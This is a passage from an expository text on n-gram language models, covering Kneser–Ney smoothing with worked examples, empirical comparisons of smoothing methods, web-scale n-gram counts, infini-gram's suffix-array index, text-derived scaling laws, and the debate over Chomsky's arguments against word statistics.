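These scores are not probabilities, because after "bread and" the scores of all ten words add up to 1.43, not 1. They can't be used to calculate a proper perplexity, but they are enough for ranking the candidates. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) still uses this method, with the same factor of 0.4, to score possible next words.

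Interpolation and backoff treat every missing sequence as missing by accident, but some are missing because people rarely use them. In the restaurant sentences, "I" occurs 2,533 times and "to" 2,417 times, but "I to" never occurs. With so many opportunities for the pair to appear, its absence is good evidence that English speakers rarely put these words together. A model that falls back on single-word counts does not use this evidence. It makes "to" about seven times as probable after "I" as "lunch", which also never follows "I", because "to" is about seven times as common overall.

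### Kneser–Ney smoothing

Falling back on word frequency also overestimates the probability of words that are common only as part of a fixed phrase. Goodman's example is "San Francisco", which appears often enough in news text to make "Francisco" a fairly common word. If "on Francisco" is missing from the corpus, Katz backoff therefore gives it a fairly high probability. But "Francisco" almost never follows any word except "San", and the bigram count already predicts it well after "San". "Tuesday" follows many different words, so it is much more likely to appear after a new one.

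Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney built this observation into a smoothing method in 1995. When their model falls back on single words, it does not use how often a word occurs. It uses the number of different words that the word has followed:

P_cont(w) = (number of different words seen before w) / (number of distinct bigrams)

"Cont" stands for continuation. Every distinct bigram in the corpus was new the first time it occurred, so a word that has completed many distinct bigrams is likely to complete new ones.

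In the four-sentence corpus, "chips" is the equivalent of "Francisco". It occurs twice as often as "bread", but "chips" follows only "and", and "bread" follows only "ate", so both have a continuation probability of 1/11. "Fish" follows both "ate" and "sold", so its continuation probability is 2/11.

The second part of the method is a simple way to make room for the unseen words. The model subtracts the same amount d, the discount, from every count above zero. Experience with real text supports this. In 1991 Kenneth Church and William Gale counted bigrams in 22 million words of Associated Press news and then counted the same bigrams in another 22 million words. Jurafsky and Martin's *Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (2026), an appendix to their textbook, reproduces the results:

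| Count in the first half | Average count in the second half | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3.23 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 8.26 | 0.74 |

The difference is almost always close to 0.75 for counts of 2 or more. Subtracting 0.75 removes only a small part of the count for a bigram that occurred nine times, but most of it for a bigram that occurred once.

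For bigrams, the complete formula for a word w after the word v is

P(w | v) = max(C(v,w) − d, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) × P_cont(w)

λ(v) = d × T(v) / C(v)

T(v) is again the number of different words that have followed v. The model subtracts d once for each of those words, so λ(v) equals the total probability that the discounts remove.

Now take "and" as the context, with d = 0.75. "And" occurs four times, with three different words after it:

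- "Chips" followed twice, so its first term is (2 − 0.75)/4 = 0.3125.
- "Rice" and "butter" followed once each, so their first terms are (1 − 0.75)/4 = 0.0625.
- The discounts have set free 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.5625, which the model divides among all ten words according to their continuation probabilities.

| Next word after "and" | From the counts after "and" | From the continuation probability | Total |
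| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chips | 0.3125 | 0.5625 × 1/11 = 0.051 | 0.364 |
| rice, butter (each) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 × 1/11 = 0.051 | 0.114 |
| fish, ate, and (each) | 0 | 0.5625 × 2/11 = 0.102 | 0.102 |
| sold, bread (each) | 0 | 0.5625 × 1/11 = 0.051 | 0.051 |
| we, they (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals for the ten words add up to 1. "Fish", which never followed "and", is now almost as probable as "butter", which did. That would be strange in a large corpus, but here the only evidence for "and butter" is a single sentence.

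"We" and "they" still have a probability of zero because they occur only at the beginnings of sentences and never follow another word. To fix this, the full method also discounts the continuation counts and divides the freed probability equally among all the words in the vocabulary. "We" and "they" would then get about 0.03 each after "and".

The continuation probability also makes the model's predictions for a word, added up over the whole corpus, match the number of times the word occurs. The discount takes 0.75 from each distinct bigram, or 0.75 × 11 = 8.25 in total. "Chips" completes one distinct bigram, so it loses 0.75 and gets back 1/11 of the 8.25, which is also 0.75. If the model divided the 8.25 by word frequency instead, words like "Francisco" would get back more than they had lost, and the model would predict them too often.

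A model with longer contexts repeats the procedure at each length. A trigram model discounts the trigram counts and combines them with a bigram model, which discounts its own counts and combines them with a unigram model. Only the trigram level uses ordinary counts. At the bigram level, the count of "on Tuesday" is the number of different words that came before that phrase.

### The speech recognisers that needed it

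Most of these methods came from research on speech recognition, where a recogniser needs the language model to choose between phrases that sound alike. It combines the language model's probabilities with evidence from the sound, using the same formula that a touchscreen keyboard applies to touches. "It takes two" and "it takes too" sound identical, so only the language model can distinguish them. "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound nearly identical.

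In the 1970s, Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University independently built speech recognisers with n-gram models. The IBM group was also the first to use the terms "language model" and "perplexity" for this technology. Katz presented backoff in 1987 as a method for "the language model component of a speech recognizer". By the mid-1990s, backoff was perhaps the most widely used smoothing method in the field.

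There was little evidence that Katz's smoothing method was better than the alternatives. Katz had compared it with two other methods, using one corpus of 750,000 words and 100 test sentences. Other researchers had typically compared two methods on one or two corpora of a single size. In *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, an expanded version of their 1996 paper, Chen and Goodman (1999) set out to test all the popular methods under the same conditions.

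They used four corpora: a million words of mixed American writing, about 240 million words of newspaper and news agency text, 3 million words of telephone conversations, and 130 million words of television and radio news. From these they took training sets of 100 to 10 million sentences. They tuned each method separately for each training set, using separate text, and then measured how many bits per word it needed on about 50,000 words of further text. Badly chosen settings could add more than a bit per word, while the best methods usually differed by a fraction of that, so a comparison without careful tuning could easily have favoured the wrong method.

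The baseline was interpolation with a single weight for each context length. Add-one smoothing did much worse. Even adding a tuned fraction to every count, instead of 1, was competitive only on very large corpora. Katz backoff and the IBM version of interpolation, which has a weight for each group of contexts, usually did better than the baseline. Of these two, the IBM version did better on small corpora, but on the news corpora Katz backoff overtook it for trigrams once the training set had more than 50,000 to 100,000 sentences. Kneser–Ney smoothing beat all the other methods on every corpus, at every size, for both bigrams and trigrams.

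To find out why Kneser–Ney performed so well, Chen and Goodman sorted the n-grams in the test text by how often they had occurred in the training text. Katz backoff was the most accurate for high counts and Kneser–Ney for low counts, especially counts of zero. Low counts mattered more, even with large corpora. In a model trained on 10 million sentences of news, trigrams with a count of zero still accounted for about 40 percent of the total uncertainty. Chen and Goodman concluded that Kneser–Ney succeeded mainly because it uses the number of different words that precede a word instead of how often the word occurs.

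They also found that backing off was a mistake for counts of one or two. Katz backoff ignores the shorter context as soon as the longer one has a single example. If "party on Stan" and "party on Saturday" have each occurred once, it gives them the same probability, although "on Saturday" is a common phrase and "on Stan" is not. Interpolation always uses both contexts, so it can give "party on Saturday" a higher probability.

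Chen and Goodman then improved Kneser–Ney smoothing by using three discounts instead of one, for counts of one, two, and three or more. This helps because, in Church and Gale's figures, the right discount for a count of one is nearer to 0.55 than to 0.75. The modified version did better than the original in every test and became the standard for n-gram models around 2000.

The best smoothing method often saved at least 0.2 bits per word over a mediocre one, and a saving of 0.2 bits lowers perplexity by about 13 percent. Tests of a speech recogniser on broadcast news used 20 trigram models, built with four kinds of smoothing and five sizes of training set. Each bit saved per word reduced the share of wrong words by about 5.4 percentage points. Better smoothing could therefore prevent about one error per hundred words without any extra training text. This is a useful gain, but most of the recogniser's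 errors remained.

### Haddock and chips

Even the best of these methods ignores what words mean, and no choice of discount can fix that. Suppose someone writes "haddock and". A person who has read the four sentences about fish and chips, and who knows what haddock is, will expect "chips". A trigram model finds no examples of "haddock and", so it falls back on "and" alone and predicts "chips" because that is the most common word after "and" in the corpus. The prediction is right, but it would be the same if "haddock" were replaced by any other word that never appears before "and" in the corpus.

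After "fish and", the corpus has two cases of "chips", one of "rice" and none of "butter". For "haddock and", the model uses the counts after "and" alone, where "rice" and "butter" are equally common, so it assigns them the same probability. With two more sentences about bread and butter in the corpus, "butter" would have been the top prediction. The model doesn't use the counts for "fish and" here because nothing in its data connects "haddock" with "fish".

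Adding a fifth sentence, "they sold haddock", to the corpus would put "haddock" in the vocabulary, but "haddock and" would still have a count of zero. A larger corpus would contain plenty of indirect evidence that "haddock" and "fish" are alike, since people fry, smoke and buy both. But the smoothing formulas only use counts for the current context or a shorter version of it, and don't compare the words that surround "haddock" with those that surround "fish".

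Backoff always drops the earliest word first, even when that word is the most informative. In Goodman's example, the corpus contains "show Stan a good time" but not "show John a good time". To drop "John", the model must first drop "show", so it predicts "time" from "a good" alone. Skipping models loosen the requirement for an exact match by leaving a gap, so that "show … a good" matches the phrase with either name. Goodman found the gains for 5-gram models disappointing, and they were largest with about 10 million words of text. A gap also accepts any word, so "haddock and" would match "bread and" as readily as "fish and".

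Smoothing by itself makes the same predictions after "haddock and", "jam and" and "thunder and", because none of the three occurs in the corpus and all of them end in "and". It lacks a measure of which words can stand in for one another. Counts can supply a rough one. In *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues sorted words into classes by the words they occur with.

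## How much do longer phrases and more text help?

Sorting words into classes is one way to deal with "haddock and". Another is to collect enough text to include "haddock and chips". The model could then count which words followed "haddock and", without needing the information that haddock is a fish. Google researchers tried this in the 2000s, when the company had already copied a large part of the web for its search engine.

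### A trillion words

In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006), a post on Google's research blog, Franz and Brants wrote that there is "no data like more data". Most n-gram models at the time used no more than a few billion words. Google increased its corpus a thousandfold, to a trillion words, and published counts for the roughly 1.2 billion five-word sequences that occurred at least 40 times.

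Translation was one of the main uses of n-gram models. A translation program of that period had a table of phrases and their translations, and an n-gram model of English helped it choose among them. Boyd-Graber (2011), in the lecture *Language Models*, gives the example "Maria no daba una bofetada a la bruja verde". The table offers "did not give" or "did not", "a slap" or "slap", and "witch green" or "green witch". The n-gram model gives a higher probability to "Mary did not slap the green witch" because English writers put those words in that order.

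In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Xu and colleagues measured how much translations from Arabic improved as the English corpus grew. Their largest corpus had about 2 trillion tokens and produced a model with about 300 billion n-grams. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Each doubling of the corpus added more than half a point up to a few billion words, but only about 0.15 points at the largest sizes.

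Coverage, the share of 5-grams in the test text that also occurred in the corpus, kept rising by two to four percentage points with every doubling, even at the largest corpus sizes. The extra matches evidently helped less, perhaps partly because the largest corpus was general web text, which resembled the test text less than the smaller news corpora did.

The largest model used stupid backoff, the method that multiplies the score by 0.4 whenever it moves to a shorter context. Kneser–Ney smoothing needed five rounds of processing across Google's machines instead of three, and much more storage. Stupid backoff gave worse translations on small corpora, but Boyd-Graber notes that it overtook Kneser–Ney as the corpus grew. With enough text, being able to use all of it mattered more than the choice of smoothing method.

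Google's published counts left out every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times, so they were of little help with rare phrases. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) built a table that kept even the sequences that occurred once, because Kneser–Ney smoothing requires those counts. They took 975 billion tokens from a public copy of the web, after removing repeated text such as menus and legal notices. The resulting 5-gram model had over 500 billion distinct n-grams and improved translations by 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points.

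Coverage can get very high when people write about the same things in the same way. *Voice Search Language Modeling* (Chelba, 2011) describes a Google model built from 230 billion words of search queries. Its table contained 97 percent of the trigrams in new queries, 88 percent of the 4-grams and 77 percent of the 5-grams. Queries are short and repetitive, so these figures are probably near the highest coverage that counting can reach.

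Storage was a second limit. The unpruned trigram model for the same queries had 7.7 billion n-grams and a perplexity of 132. Cutting it to 15 million n-grams raised the perplexity to 190 and lowered the share of trigrams it covered from 97 to 47 percent.

### Diminishing returns

Larger corpora can't always solve sparsity, and Boyd-Graber attributes this to Zipf's law. The law states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 10,000th most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the 100th. A few words are very common and a great many are rare, and there are even more rare phrases. Extra text mostly adds examples of common phrases, which the model already predicts well. It also adds some rare phrases, but each is so rare that the average prediction hardly changes.

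*Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015) estimates how much more text would help a 5-gram model with Kneser–Ney smoothing. The researchers measured perplexity on growing samples of their corpus and extended the curve. Beyond a trillion words, each tenfold increase in text would lower perplexity by less than 6 percent, so a thousandfold increase would lower it by about 17 percent at most. The fitted curve levels off at a perplexity of about 73. These figures depend on the curve's shape because the model was already too large to scale up easily. Its table for 8 billion words took up 362 gigabytes, or 69 in a compact format, which the researchers considered impractical for commercial speech recognition.

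Longer n-grams did not seem to help much either. In tests from 2001 with n-grams of up to 20 words, performance levelled off between five and seven words. It also levelled off with far more text, in a small experiment described in the blog post *using google as language model* (2006). Its author used the number of pages Google found for a phrase as the phrase's count, assumed that Google had indexed about 10 trillion English words, and tested the predictions on a text of 1,557 words. The bigram model needed 9.31 bits per word, the 4-gram model 8.58, and the 6-gram model 8.53.

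Such a plateau has two possible causes. Words further back may carry little information about the next one, in which case a short context is enough. Or they may carry a lot, but the corpus has too few examples of each long context for the counts to be useful. In the second case, a model should do better if it uses a long context wherever the corpus has one and a short context elsewhere.

### Matching phrases of any length

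Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a model of this kind from 5 trillion tokens, the largest n-gram model up to that time. It has no fixed n. It looks for the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and counts what came next:

P(w | context) = C(h,w) / C(h), where h is the longest ending of the context with C(h) > 0

The Reactive Keyboard did much the same with letters in the 1980s. Suppose the corpus is the four sentences about fish and chips, and someone writes "yesterday they sold fish and". "Yesterday" does not occur in the corpus, so the longest match is "they sold fish and". That phrase occurs once, followed by "chips", so "chips" gets a probability of 1.

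Katz backoff and stupid backoff shorten the context for each candidate word that never followed it. Infini-gram shortens the context only if the context itself never occurred, so all the candidates share one context and their probabilities add up to 1 without correction. But words that never followed the matched context get a probability of zero again, so Liu and colleagues did not report perplexity for the model on its own.

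A table of counts would be too large to be practical here. Infini-gram estimates that a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and the table's size grows almost exponentially with n. Across all lengths, the 5-trillion-token corpus contains at least 2 quadrillion distinct n-grams. Infini-gram stores the corpus itself instead of these counts, along with an index that makes counting any phrase fast.

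The index is a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes, one for each starting position, and sorting them alphabetically gives this list:

| Row | Suffix | Position where it starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the last column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The program doesn't need to store the suffixes, because it can read each one from the original string by starting at the given position.

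Sorting puts all the occurrences of a sequence next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "a" fill rows 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. Only row 3 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once. One of the four "a"s is the last letter of the string, and the other three are followed by "a", "b" and "c", so the probability of "b" after "a" is 1/3.

The rows are sorted, so to count a phrase the program needs to find only the first and last rows that begin with it. It finds each one by checking the middle row, deciding which half to search next, and repeating. For 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps per row. Finding the longest match is also quick. If a phrase occurs in the corpus, so does every ending of that phrase, so the program can narrow down the longest matching length by testing only a few lengths.

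The array covers phrases of every length with one entry per token of text. Each token takes two bytes and its entry takes five, so 1.4 trillion tokens need about 10 terabytes, roughly a third of the size of the 5-gram table. Building the index took two days on one computer with 128 processor cores. The whole index can stay on disk, and counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

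### What the longest match predicts

For their main test, Liu and colleagues used a smaller corpus of 360 billion tokens (pieces of words) from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. They tested on 50 documents from each type of source, taken from a part of the Pile that its creators had set aside, and cut each document off at 1,024 tokens.

Documents that overlapped too much with the test text first had to be removed from the corpus. If the corpus contains a copy of a test document, the longest match will lead to it, and the model can copy out the rest. The larger the corpus, the harder this is to avoid. *Using google as language model* reports difficulty finding any text that Google did not already contain. It is also not obvious which overlaps to remove. A sentence that appears in both places may be a leak, or it may be a quotation that people really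 do repeat, and a model deserves credit for predicting those.

A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. By this standard, infini-gram predicted 47 percent of tokens and a 5-gram model with the same corpus predicted 29 percent. The standard is slightly strict, since the right token can be the model's first choice with a probability below 0.5. This probably lowers the 5-gram model's score more, because shorter contexts have more continuations sharing the probability. Even so, an 18-point gap on the same text is good evidence that words outside a 5-gram's context help predict the next token.

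The lengths of the matches support this. For more than 90 percent of tokens, the corpus contained at least the previous four tokens as a sequence, which is all the context a 5-gram model can use. So the 5-gram model rarely lacked an example of its context. It did badly because four tokens often have several possible continuations. The median match was six tokens long, not counting the token being predicted. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, accuracy was above 75 percent.

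The number of times the matched context had occurred made surprisingly little difference. The smoothing methods all treat a single example as weak evidence, which is right for short contexts, as "party on Stan" showed. But a single long match is stronger evidence. If two writers have used the same fifteen tokens, both are probably using a set phrase, a title or a quotation, and the next token will usually be the same too.

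For more than half of the tokens, the longest match had only one continuation in the corpus. Infini-gram predicted 75 percent of these tokens correctly, which accounts for at least 37 of its 47 percentage points of accuracy. On the remaining tokens, where the longest match had several continuations, it was right at most about one time in five. When it got a single-continuation token wrong, it had given the actual next token a probability of zero.

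Infini-gram was good at finishing words that span several tokens, such as "hippopotamus", and common phrases, such as predicting "in" after "born". It could also finish a name the writer had begun, predicting the rest of "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was bad at facts, such as predicting a name the writer had not yet begun. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its limited use of context. To predict where someone studied, a model has to use the person's name, which may be two sentences back. The longest match is usually far too short to include the name, because it extends back only until the writer's wording differs from everything in the corpus.

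Suppose a corpus contains "the waiter brought us fish and chips" many times but never "haddock and". After "the waiter brought us haddock and", the longest match is "and" alone. The model can't use the four words before "haddock", because a match has to be an unbroken run of words ending at "and". A larger corpus is more likely to contain "haddock and", but the same problem will occur with rarer fish names.

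### What is another word of context worth?

Infini-gram shows that longer contexts help where the corpus has them, but not how much information earlier words carry in general, because contexts with long matches are atypical. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured that information by estimating Hₙ, the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. Shannon estimated the same quantity for letters.

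They could not calculate the entropy from counts because long contexts are too rare, so they trained transformers on the text and measured how many bits the networks needed for the next token at each context length. No model can need fewer bits on average than the true entropy, so each result is an upper limit on it. As they added training text, the limits stabilized, at least for short contexts, and different transformer designs gave consistent results. This suggests that the figures reflect the text more than the networks.

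The entropy fell as a power of the context length:

Hₙ − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

H_∞ is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited context, so the left side is the uncertainty that more context could remove. The exponent γ was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles.

With these exponents, doubling the context removes about 20 percent of the removable uncertainty for the stories and 17 percent for Wikipedia. Going from 16 tokens to 32 removes the same proportion of what is left as going from one token to two, while adding just a seventeenth token removes only about 2 percent. To halve the removable uncertainty, a model needs about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times as much for Wikipedia. Distant words therefore help, but each one adds so little that a model has to use a great many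 of them to benefit.

How much text does it take to learn to use them? Cagnetta and colleagues answer this with a second measurement, of how strongly two tokens are correlated when they are n positions apart. "Fish" makes "chips" more likely two words later and, to a smaller degree, twenty words later. The correlation falls off as n^(−β), where β is another exponent that can be measured from the text. But any corpus also contains chance correlations, which shrink only with the square root of its size. In a corpus of P tokens they are about as large as 1/√P. A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from this noise, so the furthest useful distance n* is where the two are equal:

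(n*)^(−β) = P^(−1/2), which gives n* = P^(1/(2β))

If β were 1, for example, a model would need four times as much text to use words twice as far back. Putting this distance into the formula for the entropy predicts how a network's loss (its average uncertainty about the next token) should fall as the training text grows:

loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Researchers had long known from experiments that the loss of neural language models falls as a power of the amount of training text. People who train large models use this relationship, called a neural scaling law, to decide how much text to collect, but nobody had been able to calculate the exponent from the text itself. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on growing portions of both collections, and the exponent they measured closely matched the predicted one without any adjustment to make it fit. Both collections are tiny by the standards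 of large language models, so the formula still has to be tested on larger ones.

### Why tables run out of text

The prediction assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the words within the useful distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for n-gram models, which record whole sequences rather than pairs of tokens. The number of possible pairs is the same at every distance, so a moderate amount of text is enough to learn how two tokens ten positions apart are related. But an n-gram table needs a separate entry for each combination of ten tokens.

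The number of possible word combinations grows exponentially with phrase length. Suppose that only 20 words could plausibly follow at any point, far fewer than in real English. There would then be 400 plausible contexts of two words, 3.2 million of five words and about 10 trillion of ten words. Each further word of context would take 20 times as much text to cover equally well, so a count-based model's usable context grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. By this rough estimate, going from 360 billion tokens to 5 trillion would lengthen infini-gram's typical match by less than one token.

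*What's in a Tree* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compares models including smoothed counts, infini-gram, some older neural networks and several transformers. The comparison used 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a vocabulary of 8,192, and contexts of up to 32 tokens, including the token to be predicted.

They also introduced a new kind, the tree-gram, which looks at a fixed number of tokens, like an n-gram model, but has no table of contexts and has more in common with a neural network. It represents each token by a list of numbers. It combines neighbouring lists, mostly in pairs, by multiplying them number by number and adjusting the result with weights learned in training, then combines the results in the same way. A window of 32 tokens takes five rounds, after which the model works back down the tree to a prediction for the last position. A longer window requires more combining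 steps, but it doesn't need a new entry for every possible sequence.

The transformers all reached nearly the same loss at each context length, and Das and colleagues take that loss to be the true entropy of the text. Tree-grams matched it up to about n = 8 (seven tokens of context). At longer contexts, the count-based models, including infini-gram, did much worse than the transformers, even though TinyStories' small vocabulary and simple, repetitive plots should suit counting better than most text does.

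Beyond eight tokens, tree-grams fell behind the deeper transformers. Compared with transformers of the same size and amount of training, they did better than those with few layers, but only up to about eight tokens. Longer lists of numbers steadily narrowed the gap. Part of the gap may come from training, since researchers have years of experience training transformers, while Das and colleagues had no such experience with tree-grams to draw on.

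They also had tree-grams generate text, as Shannon had done with his book. The output made sense only from one word to the next with a window of three tokens, but it held together for whole sentences with a window of 32 tokens and long enough lists of numbers.

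## Can word statistics separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences?

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, but linguists have usually wanted a description of a language to distinguish its sentences from strings of words that are not sentences. Chomsky argued in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) that word statistics cannot do this. Most theoretical linguists accepted his conclusion and took little interest in statistical models for decades.

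Chomsky gave two arguments that word statistics cannot separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The first is about sentences that nobody has written before, and later experiments have refuted most of it. The second is a logical argument about words that depend on each other across a distance, and it holds for every n-gram model.

### Colorless green ideas

The first argument compares two strings of words:

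- colorless green ideas sleep furiously
- furiously sleep ideas green colorless

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, and Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in the first had ever occurred together. Yet English speakers read the first aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence and the second with a falling tone on every word, like a list. An n-gram model has no counts for either string, so Chomsky concluded that it could not distinguish them at any value of n. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he wrote that any statistical model would reject both as "equally 'remote' from English".

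More broadly, Chomsky expected grammatical and ungrammatical strings to appear throughout a list of all five-word strings ranked by the probability an n-gram model gives them. He thought a larger n would not help, because the model would reject more and more grammatical sentences as improbable and still accept huge numbers of ungrammatical strings.

### Dependencies without a limit

The second argument starts from pairs of words that require each other. "If" needs a later "then", "either" needs "or", and a singular subject needs a singular verb. A whole sentence can stand between the two words, and that sentence can contain another such pair:

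If either the man who said that they sold fish is arriving today or the shop is open, then we can eat.

Here "man … is" sits inside "either … or", which sits inside "if … then". The second halves of these pairs come in reverse order. English grammar allows any number of such layers.

Chomsky used the fact that English clauses can be nested without limit to rule out finite-state models, a much larger class than n-grams. A finite-state model has a fixed number of internal states and produces a sentence from left to right, moving between states as it goes. Suppose each layer of nesting can begin with "if" or "either". After m beginnings there are 2ᵐ possible sequences, and each requires a different series of endings. The model has to be in a different state for each sequence, so it needs at least 2ᵐ states. Ten layers need 1,024 states, and no fixed number is enough for all of English.

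One objection is that nobody speaks in sentences with ten nested layers. Chomsky replied that if sentence length were limited, even a list of sentences would count as a finite-state grammar, but one too complex to be of much use.

An n-gram model is a finite-state model whose state is the last n−1 words, and it fails much sooner. No nesting is necessary, only distance:

- The cook who fried the fish and chips is tired.
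- The cooks who fried the fish and chips are tired.

A 5-gram model predicts the verb from the four words before it, "the fish and chips", which are the same in both sentences. It therefore gives "is" the same probability in both, and the same goes for "are". Whichever verb the model rates more probable will be wrong for one of the two subjects, "the cook" or "the cooks".

An 8-gram model would have "cook" or "cooks" in its context, but it too would fail on a longer sentence. Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* gives an example that can be extended to any length: "I never, ever, ever …" must continue with "fiddle around", and "She never, ever, ever …" with "fiddles around". Each extra "ever" moves the subject one word further from the verb, so for any n, some version is too long for an n-gram model to get right.

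A finite-state model can handle Norvig's sentences by taking one route through its states after "I" and another after "she". Chomsky's paper includes a similar device with only three states. Only unlimited nesting is beyond every finite-state model. Neither problem is an argument against probabilistic models in general. Norvig notes that some have no fixed window, such as grammars that give a probability to each rule for building phrases.

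### Sixteen classes of words

As Pereira pointed out in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000), the first argument assumes that unseen word sequences must have a probability of zero, which smoothing had made unnecessary before Chomsky wrote *Syntactic Structures*. But smoothing only gets rid of the zeros. To rank the two strings correctly, a model also needs some evidence about which unseen pairs are more likely. Pereira used a bigram model with hidden word classes:

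p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x)

Here x is the previous word, y is the next word, and the sum runs over all the classes c. The previous word determines how probable each class is, and the class determines how probable each next word is. Pereira's model had 16 classes. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a model with that many classes has only 320,000 probabilities to estimate, compared with 100 million for an ordinary bigram table, so there is far more evidence for each one.

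The program infers the classes from the corpus, starting with arbitrary probabilities. For every pair of neighbouring words, it calculates how likely each class is to have linked them. It then uses the results to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the probabilities barely change. Words with similar successors end up leading to the same classes.

Here is an example with invented numbers and only two classes. Class 1 contains mostly nouns and class 2 mostly verbs. "Green" leads to class 1 with a probability of 0.9, because the corpus contains phrases like "green grass" and "green car". "Ideas" has a probability of 0.001 within class 1, because the corpus contains "new ideas" and "good ideas". "Ideas" itself usually leads to class 2, and "green" is rare in both classes. Then

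p(ideas | green) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000901

p(green | ideas) = 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000019

"Green ideas" comes out about 47 times as probable as "ideas green", even if the corpus contains neither phrase. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" has four such word pairs, and multiplying their ratios gives how much more probable the sentence is than the same words in reverse order.

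After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order. Its word classes provide evidence from similar words, which smoothing could not provide for "haddock and".

By 2000 Chomsky's sentence was famous enough to have appeared in newspapers, so Norvig repeated the comparison with books published from 1800 to 1954. His model was much cruder, with add-one smoothing and no word classes, but it still gave the sentence about 10,000 times the probability of its reversal. He also found that every pair of neighbouring words in the sentence had occurred in print, so Chomsky's assumption about the counts was wrong as well.

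### All 120 orders of the five words

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) agreed in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* that the argument fails for these two strings, but they put the ratio for trigrams at only about 38. The ratio depends heavily on the model and its corpus. Their trigram models used Kneser–Ney smoothing, and every fallback to single words brings the two strings' scores closer together because the strings contain the same five words.

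One pair of sentences is also a weak test. Sprouse and colleagues were replying to Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin, who had proposed basing a theory of grammar on sentence probabilities. Lau, Clark and Lappin pointed out that people judge sentences as more or less acceptable, and probabilities also come in degrees. Most grammars only sort strings into grammatical and ungrammatical.

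To compare the two approaches, Sprouse and colleagues trained trigram models and a recurrent network on the 100 million words of the British National Corpus. They used three sets of test sentences. One came from 150 contrasts that linguists discussed in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and another from about 100 contrasts in a syntax textbook. The third was all 120 orders of Chomsky's five words.

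People had rated the journal and textbook sentences in earlier experiments. For the 120 orders of Chomsky's five words, people saw two at a time and chose the more acceptable one, and the researchers turned the choices into ratings with a formula for ranking chess players. Three orders were rated higher than Chomsky's own, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

Long sentences and rare words lower a sentence's probability without making it any less grammatical. The researchers corrected for both:

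score = (log P(sentence) − log P(its words, by frequency alone)) / length

They then judged the scores in three ways. First, they measured how much of the variation in people's ratings the scores explained. Second, they split the scores into "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at the best cut-off and measured how much of the variation this division explained. Third, they measured how often a model gave the worse sentence of a pair the higher score.

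| Measure | Sentences | Trigram models | Recurrent network | Linguists' labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation explained by scores | Journal | 14–15% | 13% | – |
| | Textbook | 27–28% | 31% | – |
| | 120 orders | 10% | 20% | – |
| Variation explained by two categories | Journal | 14–18% | 16% | 61% |
| | Textbook | 27–29% | 26% | 75% |
| Pairs in the wrong order | Journal | 23% | 24% | – |
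| | Textbook | 15% | 12% | – |
| | 120 orders | 35% | 12% | – |

The models made a real gain on the first measure, because a yes-or-no grammar makes no predictions about degrees of acceptability. On the second, they did far worse than the labels that linguists had given the sentences. This comparison favors the labels, though, because they record linguists' judgments of the same sentences, and nobody has built a single grammar that produces all the labels in the journal. Sprouse and colleagues treat the journal figure as an upper limit for such a grammar.

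The third measure is the most direct test of Chomsky's claim. The trigram models put 77 percent of the journal pairs in the right order, which would be very unlikely if word statistics were unrelated to grammar. But they got nearly a quarter wrong, and the recurrent network did no better on these pairs despite its longer memory. It did make about a third as many errors as the trigram models on the 120 orders. Sprouse and colleagues think the results support part of Chomsky's point. Odd meanings and bad grammar both make phrases rare, so they are hard to distinguish using n-gram counts.

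### Learning from pairs that never occur

In real text it is hard to be sure that a word pair is new. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005), in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, avoided this problem by using artificial languages. In the first, 12 consonants stood for words, with three each for adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs. Every sentence had one word of each type, in that order. Forty-nine students saw 60 sentences twice each and typed them from memory. The researchers had left certain letter pairs out of these sentences.

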